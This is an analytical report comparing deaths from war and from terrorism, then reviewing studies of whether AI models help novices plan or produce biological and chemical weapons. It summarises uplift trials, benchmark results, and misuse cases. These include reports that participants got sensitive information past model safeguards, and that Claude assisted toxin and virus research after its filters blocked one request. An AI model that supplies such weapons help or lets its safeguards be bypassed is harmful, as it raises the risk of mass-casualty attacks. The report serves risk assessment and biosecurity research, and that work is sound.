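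Fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels, which UCDP counts separately, killed about 14,500 people in 2025. One-sided violence, UCDP's category for the deliberate killing of civilians by governments or organised groups, killed about 76,500. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) puts the total for all three categories at about 244,600. PRIO's summary calls all these deaths "battle-related", but nearly a third of the victims were civilians killed in one-sided violence.

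The terrorism figure comes from TerrorismTracker, a database in which the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly has logged publicly reported attacks since January 2007. The institute leaves out violence by governments, so killings by the Taliban stopped counting as terrorism when the group took power in Afghanistan in 2021.

The table compares the two counts over three years. The 2023 war figure appears on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian news service, and the 2024 figure comes from PRIO (2025).

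| Year | Deaths in state-based conflict, first count | Deaths from terrorism | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 122,000 | 8,654 | 14 to 1 |
| 2024 | 129,000 | 7,714 | 17 to 1 |
| 2025 | 153,000 | 5,582 | 27 to 1 |

UCDP often raises its figures as more evidence arrives. Rustad now ranks 2024 as deadlier than 2025, so the revised figure for 2024 must be above 153,000, which makes that year's ratio at least 20 to 1. On the revised figures, the ratio rose in 2025 only because terrorists killed fewer people.

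Some deaths are probably counted as both terrorism deaths and war deaths. In October 2025 fighters from JNIM, a jihadist coalition in West Africa with roots in al-Qaeda, killed about 120 soldiers at a military position in Burkina Faso. The institute lists this as the year's deadliest terrorist attack, but under UCDP's rules the same deaths count as civil war deaths. About three-quarters of the people terrorists killed in Burkina Faso that year were soldiers or police.

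The index also omits violence that many people would call terrorism. In the same month, a paramilitary alliance captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher, and tens of thousands of civilians died in the massacre, according to PRIO. Sudan scores zero on the index, which means that the index has recorded no terrorist attack there in five years. If the index had counted the massacre as terrorism, its worldwide death toll for 2025 would have been several times higher.

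### Armies, militias and lone attackers

Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all deaths in state-based conflict. The war, fought mainly by the conventional forces of two states, killed about 17 times as many people as all the world's terrorists. It was one of eight conflicts between states that year, up from two in 2023 and the most since UCDP's records began in 1946. The other 57 state-based conflicts were civil, according to WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*.

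Wars between states have not always caused most battle deaths. Africa had more than 330,000 battle deaths between 2021 and 2023, and much of the worldwide increase came from the civil war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The total for state-based conflict includes deaths caused by rebels in civil wars, so it does not measure killings by governments alone.

Groups without a state did most of the deliberate killing of civilians in 2025. Governments killed almost 5,900 of the 76,500 victims of one-sided violence, and other groups killed the remaining 70,600 or so. These figures support the 2002 claim less than they might seem to, because most of those victims died in Sudan, and the force responsible for the worst massacre resembled an army much more than it did a few people with a catastrophic technology. It could besiege and capture a city.

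Large organisations also cause most deaths from terrorism. Islamic State, JNIM, the Pakistani Taliban and al-Shabaab in Somalia caused 70% of them in 2025. Al-Shabaab had an estimated 15,000 to 18,000 fighters in 2022. It collects taxes, and in 2025 it advanced to within 50 kilometres of the Somali capital. JNIM controls large rural areas of Mali and Burkina Faso, and outside assessments suggest that Burkina Faso's army holds 30% of the country or less. The Pakistani Taliban hold no territory, but they carried out 595 attacks in 2025, mostly near the Afghan border.

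Only about 1% of terrorism deaths, roughly 60, occurred outside countries affected by conflict. Terrorism killed 57 people in Western countries. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) attributes 93% of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years to lone attackers, who were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more.

| Violence in 2025 | Deaths |
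|---|---|
| War between Russia and Ukraine | at least 94,700 |
| All other state-based conflicts | about 58,000 |
| One-sided violence by non-state groups | about 70,600 |
| One-sided violence by governments | about 5,900 |
| Fighting between non-state groups | about 14,500 |
| Terrorism by the four deadliest organisations | 3,869 |
| Terrorism outside countries affected by conflict | about 60 |

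(The two rows for terrorism overlap with the rows above them, so the table has no meaningful total.)

The attackers who best fit the definition of a small group therefore kill very few people in most years. They can do much more harm by provoking a war. The Hamas attack of October 2023 killed about 1,150 people, and by the end of that year the bombing and fighting in Gaza had killed some 23,000, about twenty times as many. Hamas was not a small group, but al-Qaeda's attack in 2001 also led to the invasion of Afghanistan. If groups are held responsible for deaths in the wars they provoke, terrorism looks far more dangerous, though most of the killing still requires an army.

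In the United States, however, whose safety the 2002 strategy concerned, small groups kill more people in a typical year than foreign armies do. Terrorists killed 28 people there in 2025, and no foreign army attacked American territory. But 28 deaths would hardly justify a national strategy, and the Bush administration based its argument on what small groups might do with much deadlier weapons.

### Why yearly averages mislead

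Rustad reports that more people died in battle between 2021 and 2025 than in the previous twenty years combined, so the yearly average more than quadrupled. A forecast based on those twenty years would have been far too low. Rustad also reports that deaths from one-sided violence rose even faster, from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, American deaths from terrorism would take more than a century to match the toll of 11 September 2001.

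These jumps are typical of harm with a heavy tail. Statisticians often describe such a tail with a power law:

Chance that an event kills at least x people = C ÷ x^(α − 1)

Here C is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The formula applies only above some minimum size, because small events follow a different pattern.

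The computer scientist Aaron Clauset has estimated α for both kinds of violence. Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, found a value of about 2.4 for attacks that killed ten or more people. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found about 1.53 for the deaths of soldiers in the larger wars between states. These exponents give the following results:

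| How much deadlier the event is | How much rarer, for terrorist attacks | How much rarer, for wars between states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25 times | 3.4 times |
| 100 times | about 630 times | about 11 times |
| 1,000 times | about 16,000 times | about 39 times |

The difference determines which events cause most of the deaths. Attacks that kill hundreds of people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill tens, but each kills about ten times as many, so in total they cause about 40% as many deaths. Attacks that kill thousands cause about 40% as many deaths as those that kill hundreds. In the long run, most of the deaths in this range come from attacks that kill a few dozen people each.

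In war, by contrast, a few enormous conflicts account for most of the deaths. A war ten times as deadly is only 3.4 times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as many deaths as the one before. When α is below 2, the model's average is infinite. The world's population limits how many people a real war can kill, but an average taken over any ordinary period is still nearly useless, because the next record-breaking war can kill more people than all the wars in that period combined.

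Yearly averages therefore understate the danger from wars more than the danger from terrorism, at least terrorism of the kind seen so far. The ratio of 27 to 1 comes from a year without a world war, so it probably understates how much deadlier wars are in the long run.

### Was 9/11 a freak event?

Clauset and Woodard used data on more than 13,000 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2007. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack in the data. Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11 to 35% chance that at least one attack that large would occur somewhere in the world during those forty years. An attack on that scale was unusual, but the pattern of smaller attacks gave no reason to think it almost impossible.

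The range is wide partly because several different curves fit the known attacks about equally well. They diverge for the largest attacks, where there is the least data, and the choice of curve can triple the estimate.

Clauset and Woodard also estimated a roughly 20 to 50% chance of another attack as large in the ten years from 2012, if the rate of terrorist attacks stayed about the same. By the usual counts, no single attack in that decade was as deadly. This is only weak evidence against their forecast, which implied a roughly 50 to 80% chance of no such attack.

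In a 2018 paper, Clauset applied similar methods to the "long peace", the absence of very large wars between states since 1945. Using data on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, about one every two years, he built models in which the underlying risk of war never changes. These models often produced quiet periods as long as the one after 1945, and violent ones like the thirty years before it. The long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could show that the risk had fallen.

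Even given Clauset's result, President Bush may have been right in 2002 to be hopeful about peace between the great powers. Nuclear deterrence, trade or international institutions may have made large wars less likely, and there is other evidence for each of these explanations. But the decades without such a war were too few to prove that large wars had become less likely, so the recent record alone was not enough to support a judgement that armies had become a minor danger.

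### Weapons missing from the record

If an attack as deadly as 9/11 happened once every fifty years and the exponent of 2.4 held at every size, an attack that killed 100,000 people would happen about once in 6,800 years, a chance of about 0.15% per decade. In Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism, the chance of a nuclear attack on a major city is 29% per decade, about 200 times higher.

The two figures estimate different things. The power law describes the harm terrorists have done with guns, bombs, arson and hijacked aircraft, so it can predict future attacks only if they resemble past ones. Bunn guesses how often someone might acquire a weapon that no terrorist has used. Clauset and Woodard found that their estimate held up when they accounted for the type of weapon, but they could do so only for weapons that terrorists had already used.

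A contagious virus would break the pattern most completely, because an epidemic's toll depends on how many people each patient infects. If each patient infects two others and nothing slows the spread, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection and about a billion in the thirtieth. Records of shootings and bombings contain no information about that process.

The absence of such attacks is still evidence against predictions that they would be frequent. But neither that absence nor the two decades without a terrorist nuclear bomb can show whether the risk is small or very small.

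Data on war have the same gap. Clauset's data include one war in which a country used nuclear weapons, and its enemy had none. The record is therefore little help in estimating how many people would die in a war between two nuclear powers. Estimates of the worst that either small groups or armies could do have to rely on judgement.

### Forecasts of engineered pandemics and nuclear war

The most systematic attempt to collect such judgements was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, held in 2022. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events over a year or two, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in a particular danger. Participants spent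 months making forecasts, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade one another.

They estimated the chances, by 2100, of human extinction and of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier estimated, in *The Precipice* (2020), the chance of an "existential catastrophe" over the next century. The term covers extinction and any other disaster that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

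| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | More than 10% of humanity dies | 0.8% | 4% |
| Specialists (median) | More than 10% of humanity dies | 3% | 8% |
| Superforecasters (median) | Extinction | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Specialists (median) | Extinction | 1% | 0.55% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | about 3% | about 0.1% |

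Both groups in the tournament thought nuclear war more likely than an engineered pandemic to kill a tenth of humanity, but they disagreed about which was more likely to cause extinction. Superforecasters considered nuclear war about seven times as likely to do so, while the specialists' median for pandemics was nearly double their median for nuclear war. Ord considers an engineered pandemic about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects. His ratio differs from the superforecasters' by a factor of roughly 250, though part of the gap may exist because they were estimating different outcomes.

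A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors in countries far from the targets, but a disease might spread to those countries too. This is one reason to rank pandemics above nuclear war as an extinction risk. Someone who doubts that any disease could reach everyone will estimate a much lower risk of extinction from pandemics.

Months of argument barely narrowed the disagreement between the superforecasters and the specialists, and neither group has a good claim to be trusted over the other. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions settled within a year or two, but nobody has a record of accurate predictions about 2100. The specialists know their subjects better, but people who already fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. The two figures in each of the specialists' rows also come from different people, since biologists judged pandemics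 and nuclear specialists judged nuclear war.

These forecasts are only indirect evidence about small groups and armies. A government's weapons programme or a laboratory accident could also start an engineered pandemic, so the chance that a small group will do so is lower than the table's figures. If small groups accounted for a third of the specialists' 3%, their share would be 1%, against 8% for nuclear war. The 2002 comparison excluded nuclear weapons, which understates the threat from armies, because a nuclear war would most likely grow out of a conventional one.

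The threshold is also very high, since a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. An attack that killed a million would be by far the deadliest act of terrorism in history, but neither Ord's figures nor the tournament's catastrophe forecasts cover it.

### The risk from smaller wars

Wars and small groups can also make each other more dangerous. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang study this connection in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). They argue that research on AI and war has focused almost entirely on great powers such as the United States and China. They examine all other conflicts together: wars between smaller states, wars between a great power and a smaller one, civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts involving non-state groups.

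Kempkey and colleagues set out to challenge the null hypothesis that smaller conflicts are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great-power war. Their alternative hypothesis is that the smaller conflicts are within a factor of ten of great-power war in importance. They set aside direct deaths, because good figures for those already exist, and look at whether smaller conflicts make great-power war, catastrophic terrorism, and the loss of human control over advanced AI worse.

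A small war can become a great-power war if great powers back opposite sides, the fighting escalates, and efforts to calm it fail. Kempkey and colleagues estimate this risk by multiplying the chances of each step. No Cold War proxy war led to direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to constant crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders in those crises had hours to decide, and AI may shorten that time.

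They treat the expected harm from terrorism as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the severity. They consider three ways in which smaller conflicts and AI might raise each factor. They express their judgements on the scale British intelligence analysts use, where "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50% and "likely" means 55 to 75%.

| Route | More attempts | More success | Greater severity |
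|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills out of war zones | Unlikely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

The first route matters because fighters gain tacit knowledge in war, such as how to use a weapon while an enemy is trying to stop it. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. But that rise came before the reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn about drones, so the figures are poor evidence that the war caused the rise. Kempkey and colleagues have least confidence in the third route, for which they know of no precedent.

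They conclude that more conflict outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that the null hypothesis is "poorly supported" for both terrorism and great-power war. They consider the effect on control over AI too speculative to judge. All of this depends on smaller states and non-state groups getting access to highly capable AI.

Kempkey and colleagues say they do not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they make no numerical comparison with it. This is a serious limitation, because their hypothesis is about a ratio. Their percentages also express confidence that a factor will rise, not how far it will rise. If the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity each rose by 10%, expected harm would rise by a third. If each doubled, expected harm would be eight times as high. Both outcomes are consistent with rating a rise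 "likely", but only the second would close most of a tenfold gap. The paper gives good reasons to investigate the neglected conflicts, but it does not establish whether they matter nearly as much as great-power war.

Their first route to catastrophe also makes the comparison less clear. If a militia's attack draws two great powers into war, the militia has contributed to the catastrophe, but the powers' armed forces do nearly all the killing. A government could reduce that risk by restraining the militia or keeping a reliable line of communication with its rival.

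## Can AI help a small group make a biological or chemical weapon?

AI already gives people with little scientific training a great deal of help with written biology tasks, but it helps them much less in the laboratory, or at least it did in 2025. That summer, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting the main steps of making a harmless virus, and those with AI succeeded no more often than those who had only the internet. According to a later analysis, bad advice from the AI caused many of the failures, and models have improved since the experiment.

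Like Amodei, the writer Holden Karnofsky worries that AI could give would-be attackers the skills they have mostly lacked, according to *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of analysing AI risks.

### From intention to harm

An attack has four broad stages. The attacker must plan by choosing a weapon and working out what it would take to make it, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent in a usable form, and deliver it to the victims. Delivery matters less for a contagious disease than for a poison, because the disease spreads by itself.

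Uplift is how much more able a person is to do a harmful task with an AI system than with other available help. AI can most easily provide uplift in planning, which consists of reading, writing and reasoning. In production, AI can explain a procedure or suggest why an experiment failed, but a person or a machine still has to do the work. It can also advise on acquisition and delivery, but it can't supply a laboratory.

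How much AI's help matters depends on whether it improves the stages at which the group is most likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 20% chance of acquiring what it needs, a 5% chance of producing the weapon and a 20% chance of delivering it. Its chance of success is one in 1,000. An AI that made the plan perfect would raise that to one in 500, while an AI that raised the chance of production from 5% to 50% would raise it to one in 100. Written tests of AI mostly measure help with planning, so a model could score very high on them and still add little to the danger.

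### Chatbots and biological design tools

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn mainly from text and can explain a subject to a beginner. Biological design tools learn from data such as the sequences of proteins and genomes, and propose new ones. These tools are most useful to people who already know what to ask for and can test the results. The Belfer Center considers chatbots the more immediate problem because they lower the barriers for inexperienced people. It expects AI-assisted design of pathogens to be the more destructive danger in the long term.

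Design tools have improved quickly. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, so a single researcher could make little progress in a year. By 2025 about half worked, so a small team could make progress cheaply. Kaelber, who works on both AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses jump between species, expects the team needed to produce a dangerous new variant to keep shrinking.

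He also says that AI tools can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent a wholly new one, and that they don't remove the need for supplies that few people can get. He therefore thinks the best defence against AI-assisted attacks is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses.

In September 2025 a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, reported that it had grown 16 working viruses from about 300 genomes designed by AI. All 16 infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The team was highly expert, started from a well-studied natural virus and could test every design in a laboratory, so its success is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

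The best-known chemical example predates ChatGPT. In 2022 researchers set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed 40,000 in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The Day AI Creates a Biological Weapon"). *Dark Speculation* notes that they included the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and governments had known how to make nerve agents for decades. Aum Shinrikyo used a known nerve agent to attack the Tokyo underground. A group that wants a chemical weapon already has plenty of known poisons to choose from, and a longer list doesn't help it to make or spread one. MIT Technology Review also reports that many scientists consider the present safeguards against AI-designed weapons sufficient.

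### What AI can do on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test contains the kind of question that comes up when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to carry out a project, so *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biological tasks that take several steps and require software tools. Leading models matched or exceeded experts. In a separate demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. This was a single routine procedure, and somebody else had bought and set up the robot. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), Britain's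 AI Security Institute found that the models it tested had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

These tests measure what AI can do by itself. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helped novices. The 57 participants worked on difficult problems from eight sets of written and computer tasks, with up to thirteen hours for the longest. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked in just one of these two ways.

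Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the novices' advantage may come from having more time. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

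The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. Some participants evidently rejected good advice or didn't ask for it. The gap could close as people learn to use the models better, even if the models themselves don't improve.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

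Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them how to do the laboratory work. They received a goal for each task and a list of supplies that included irrelevant items, and had to work out the rest. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

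Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks. AI did seem to help with growing cells, which 69% of the AI group did successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. This difference just missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

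Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit from AI than against a moderate one. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine participants across both groups completed the tasks.

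Those nine also show that a beginner could do the task. About one novice in seventeen completed the core steps with no more than 156 hours in the laboratory. But the novices didn't have to find a laboratory, buy supplies or hide what they were doing, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the work and divided it into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to do everything in sequence, with a far more dangerous organism.

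### Why the scores and the laboratory results differ

Zhang's novices became four times as accurate with AI, while Active Site's hardly improved. Both groups used models of the same generation, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks and how people used the models.

Experts write the questions in most biology tests and include the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details matter, or may ask the wrong question and not recognise a wrong answer. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never gave the models a picture of their work. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

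Errors also accumulate over a long procedure. A model that gives the right advice 90% of the time would score well on a test, but if a project has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, a person who follows the model's advice will finish only about 35% of the time. Real mistakes are often recoverable, and the participants could retry as often as they liked, but each failed attempt took time and they had only eight weeks.

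Many people thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge remained the main barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found a more complicated explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with a choice that a person can make entirely at a computer.

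In the AI group, only 29 participants made their final attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and only 12 completed the task. In the original analysis, most appeared to have failed in the lab, because 56 of the 60 who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had requested several options and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones.

| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
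|---|---|---|
| Participants who began the laboratory work with a workable design | 56 | 29 |
| Participants who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the laboratory work | 21% | 41% |

If all 60 had started with a workable design and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choice at the computer may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the AI's mistakes clearly caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable design still failed, and better advice at the computer might not have helped them.

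### Trials by AI developers

AI companies run uplift trials to decide what safeguards a new model needs. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares these trials with ones run by outside researchers. The comparison includes a RAND planning exercise, two Anthropic trials, a small laboratory pilot and the two larger studies of 2026.

| Trial | Participants | Work | AI models | Result |
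|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack | Not named | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Questions about several kinds of WMD | Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | Claude | No evidence of uplift |
| Laboratory pilot, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory work | Not named | AI group did better, but the trial was too small |
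| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer tasks | Mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Mid-2025 | No significant uplift in the main result |

The laboratory trials before 2026 had ten participants or fewer, so their failure to find a clear effect is very weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Developers have found larger effects when participants only had to write plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably helped novices in Anthropic's planning trials, which was one reason the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned about 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable.

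*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Scientists from neighbouring fields can use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists gain mostly speed and help with troubleshooting. If that is right, the dangerous person is more likely to be a disaffected biology graduate than the untrained loner whom Amodei fears, and trials with novices will understate the risk. But such graduates are much rarer than novices, and most have a lot to lose.

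Developers also compare new models with those that people can already use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American company Reflection, describes a trial in which a small number of participants tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection examined whether its model, Beam, helped a novice more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. This comparison measures how much releasing Beam would add to the danger, so the result would be reassuring even if both models were equally dangerous. Reflection acknowledges that its results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. At the time, it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

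### How much protection does laboratory work provide?

Sceptics point to the obstacles that remain even when an attacker has good advice. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in CTC Sentinel (2026) that many of the threats people expect from terrorists' use of AI are still hypothetical, and based more on speculation about worst cases than on anything terrorists have done. AI could even strengthen terrorists' usual preference for cheap, reliable weapons by making ordinary attacks easier too. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism.

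One argument that the barrier is weakening is that people can learn the basic skills quickly. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can master basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international competition to engineer living things each year.

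Active Site's results partly support them. Growing human cells takes sterile technique and a trained eye, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult, yet more than half of those without AI succeeded. Novices did worse on the DNA and virus tasks, and very few people completed all three tasks. Beginners can evidently manage basic technique but usually could not complete a whole project, at least in eight weeks.

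AI might replace some of the expert judgement that takes years to acquire. Kempkey and colleagues cite a warning from the research institute CNAS that AI could help non-state actors obtain biological agents sooner by troubleshooting failed experiments. Such help would also let an attacker avoid consulting a human expert, who might call the police.

Contract laboratories and automation could remove some of the manual work. A customer can pay a company to carry out procedures that the customer couldn't perform, and the robot in the *ABC-Bench* demonstration required instructions but no manual skill from its user. But every company that does part of the work might notice something suspicious, and some already screen orders for DNA. An attacker who relies on other people's laboratories therefore needs less skill but must hide the purpose of the work from more people. As a result, the strength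 of this barrier depends increasingly on how carefully suppliers check their customers.

The trials measure only planning and parts of production, and their organisers supplied the materials. For good reason, nobody tests how well AI helps people acquire or release a dangerous organism. If those stages are very difficult, a small group would have little chance of success even if AI helped it greatly in the laboratory.

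### Who has misused the models?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of this kind about its own products. All five cases involved people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

| Research | Use of Claude |
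|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, with work planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped to edit research papers |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Several weeks of planning and data analysis, on older and weaker models |
| How the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system | The model Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
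| A catalogue of animal venoms, with new painkillers as the stated aim | Building the catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Design work and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

The people involved were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. None of the cases involves a small group in the strict sense, so they are better evidence of what AI offers governments than of what it offers terrorists.

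Misuse is also hard to recognise. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times that information for making a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably detect a skilled user's intent, and that companies should offer their most powerful biological capabilities only to people whose identity and institution they have checked.

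How much Claude helped varied from case to case. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher received mostly clerical help, because the filters had kept that work on weak models. It was much less confident about its newest models. It could once say that its models were well below the level needed to help a skilled person with dangerous research, but it no longer does. Even so, Anthropic did not take the five cases as evidence that an attack was imminent.

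None of the five cases involved terrorists, but that is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic chose the most notable cases from those it had detected, and a careful group might have escaped notice. A group could also run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no company would see what it asked.

### How far does AI raise the yearly risk?

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. Two days later Stephen Casper and colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They imagine that such an attack has already happened and look for its causes in mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. They end with two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may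 occur. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports their warning that companies must act now.

The predictions concern how such an attack might happen. The most useful figures on how likely one is come from a survey connected with the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks. They did so before the results came out.

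| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% after they learned that AI had helped less than they expected. They then imagined a new laboratory trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. In that case, their median estimate was 0.7%, roughly double their first estimate. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%.

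The risk rises more slowly than laboratory success because an outbreak also requires an organism that spreads, and either someone who wants to cause an outbreak or an accident. The forecasts include accidents and releases by governments, so the risk from small groups alone must be lower. The forecasters also disagreed widely at first, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

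The forecasters expected AI to improve slowly at helping novices. Their median forecast was that 7% of participants with access to AI would complete the tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, whose results give some reason to think the forecasts are too low. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast AI improves at written tests, though they overestimated its usefulness in this trial.

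Kempkey and colleagues also expect AI to increase the danger of catastrophic terrorism, though they are especially uncertain about biological attacks. Both their judgement and the survey suggest an increase, but neither establishes its size.

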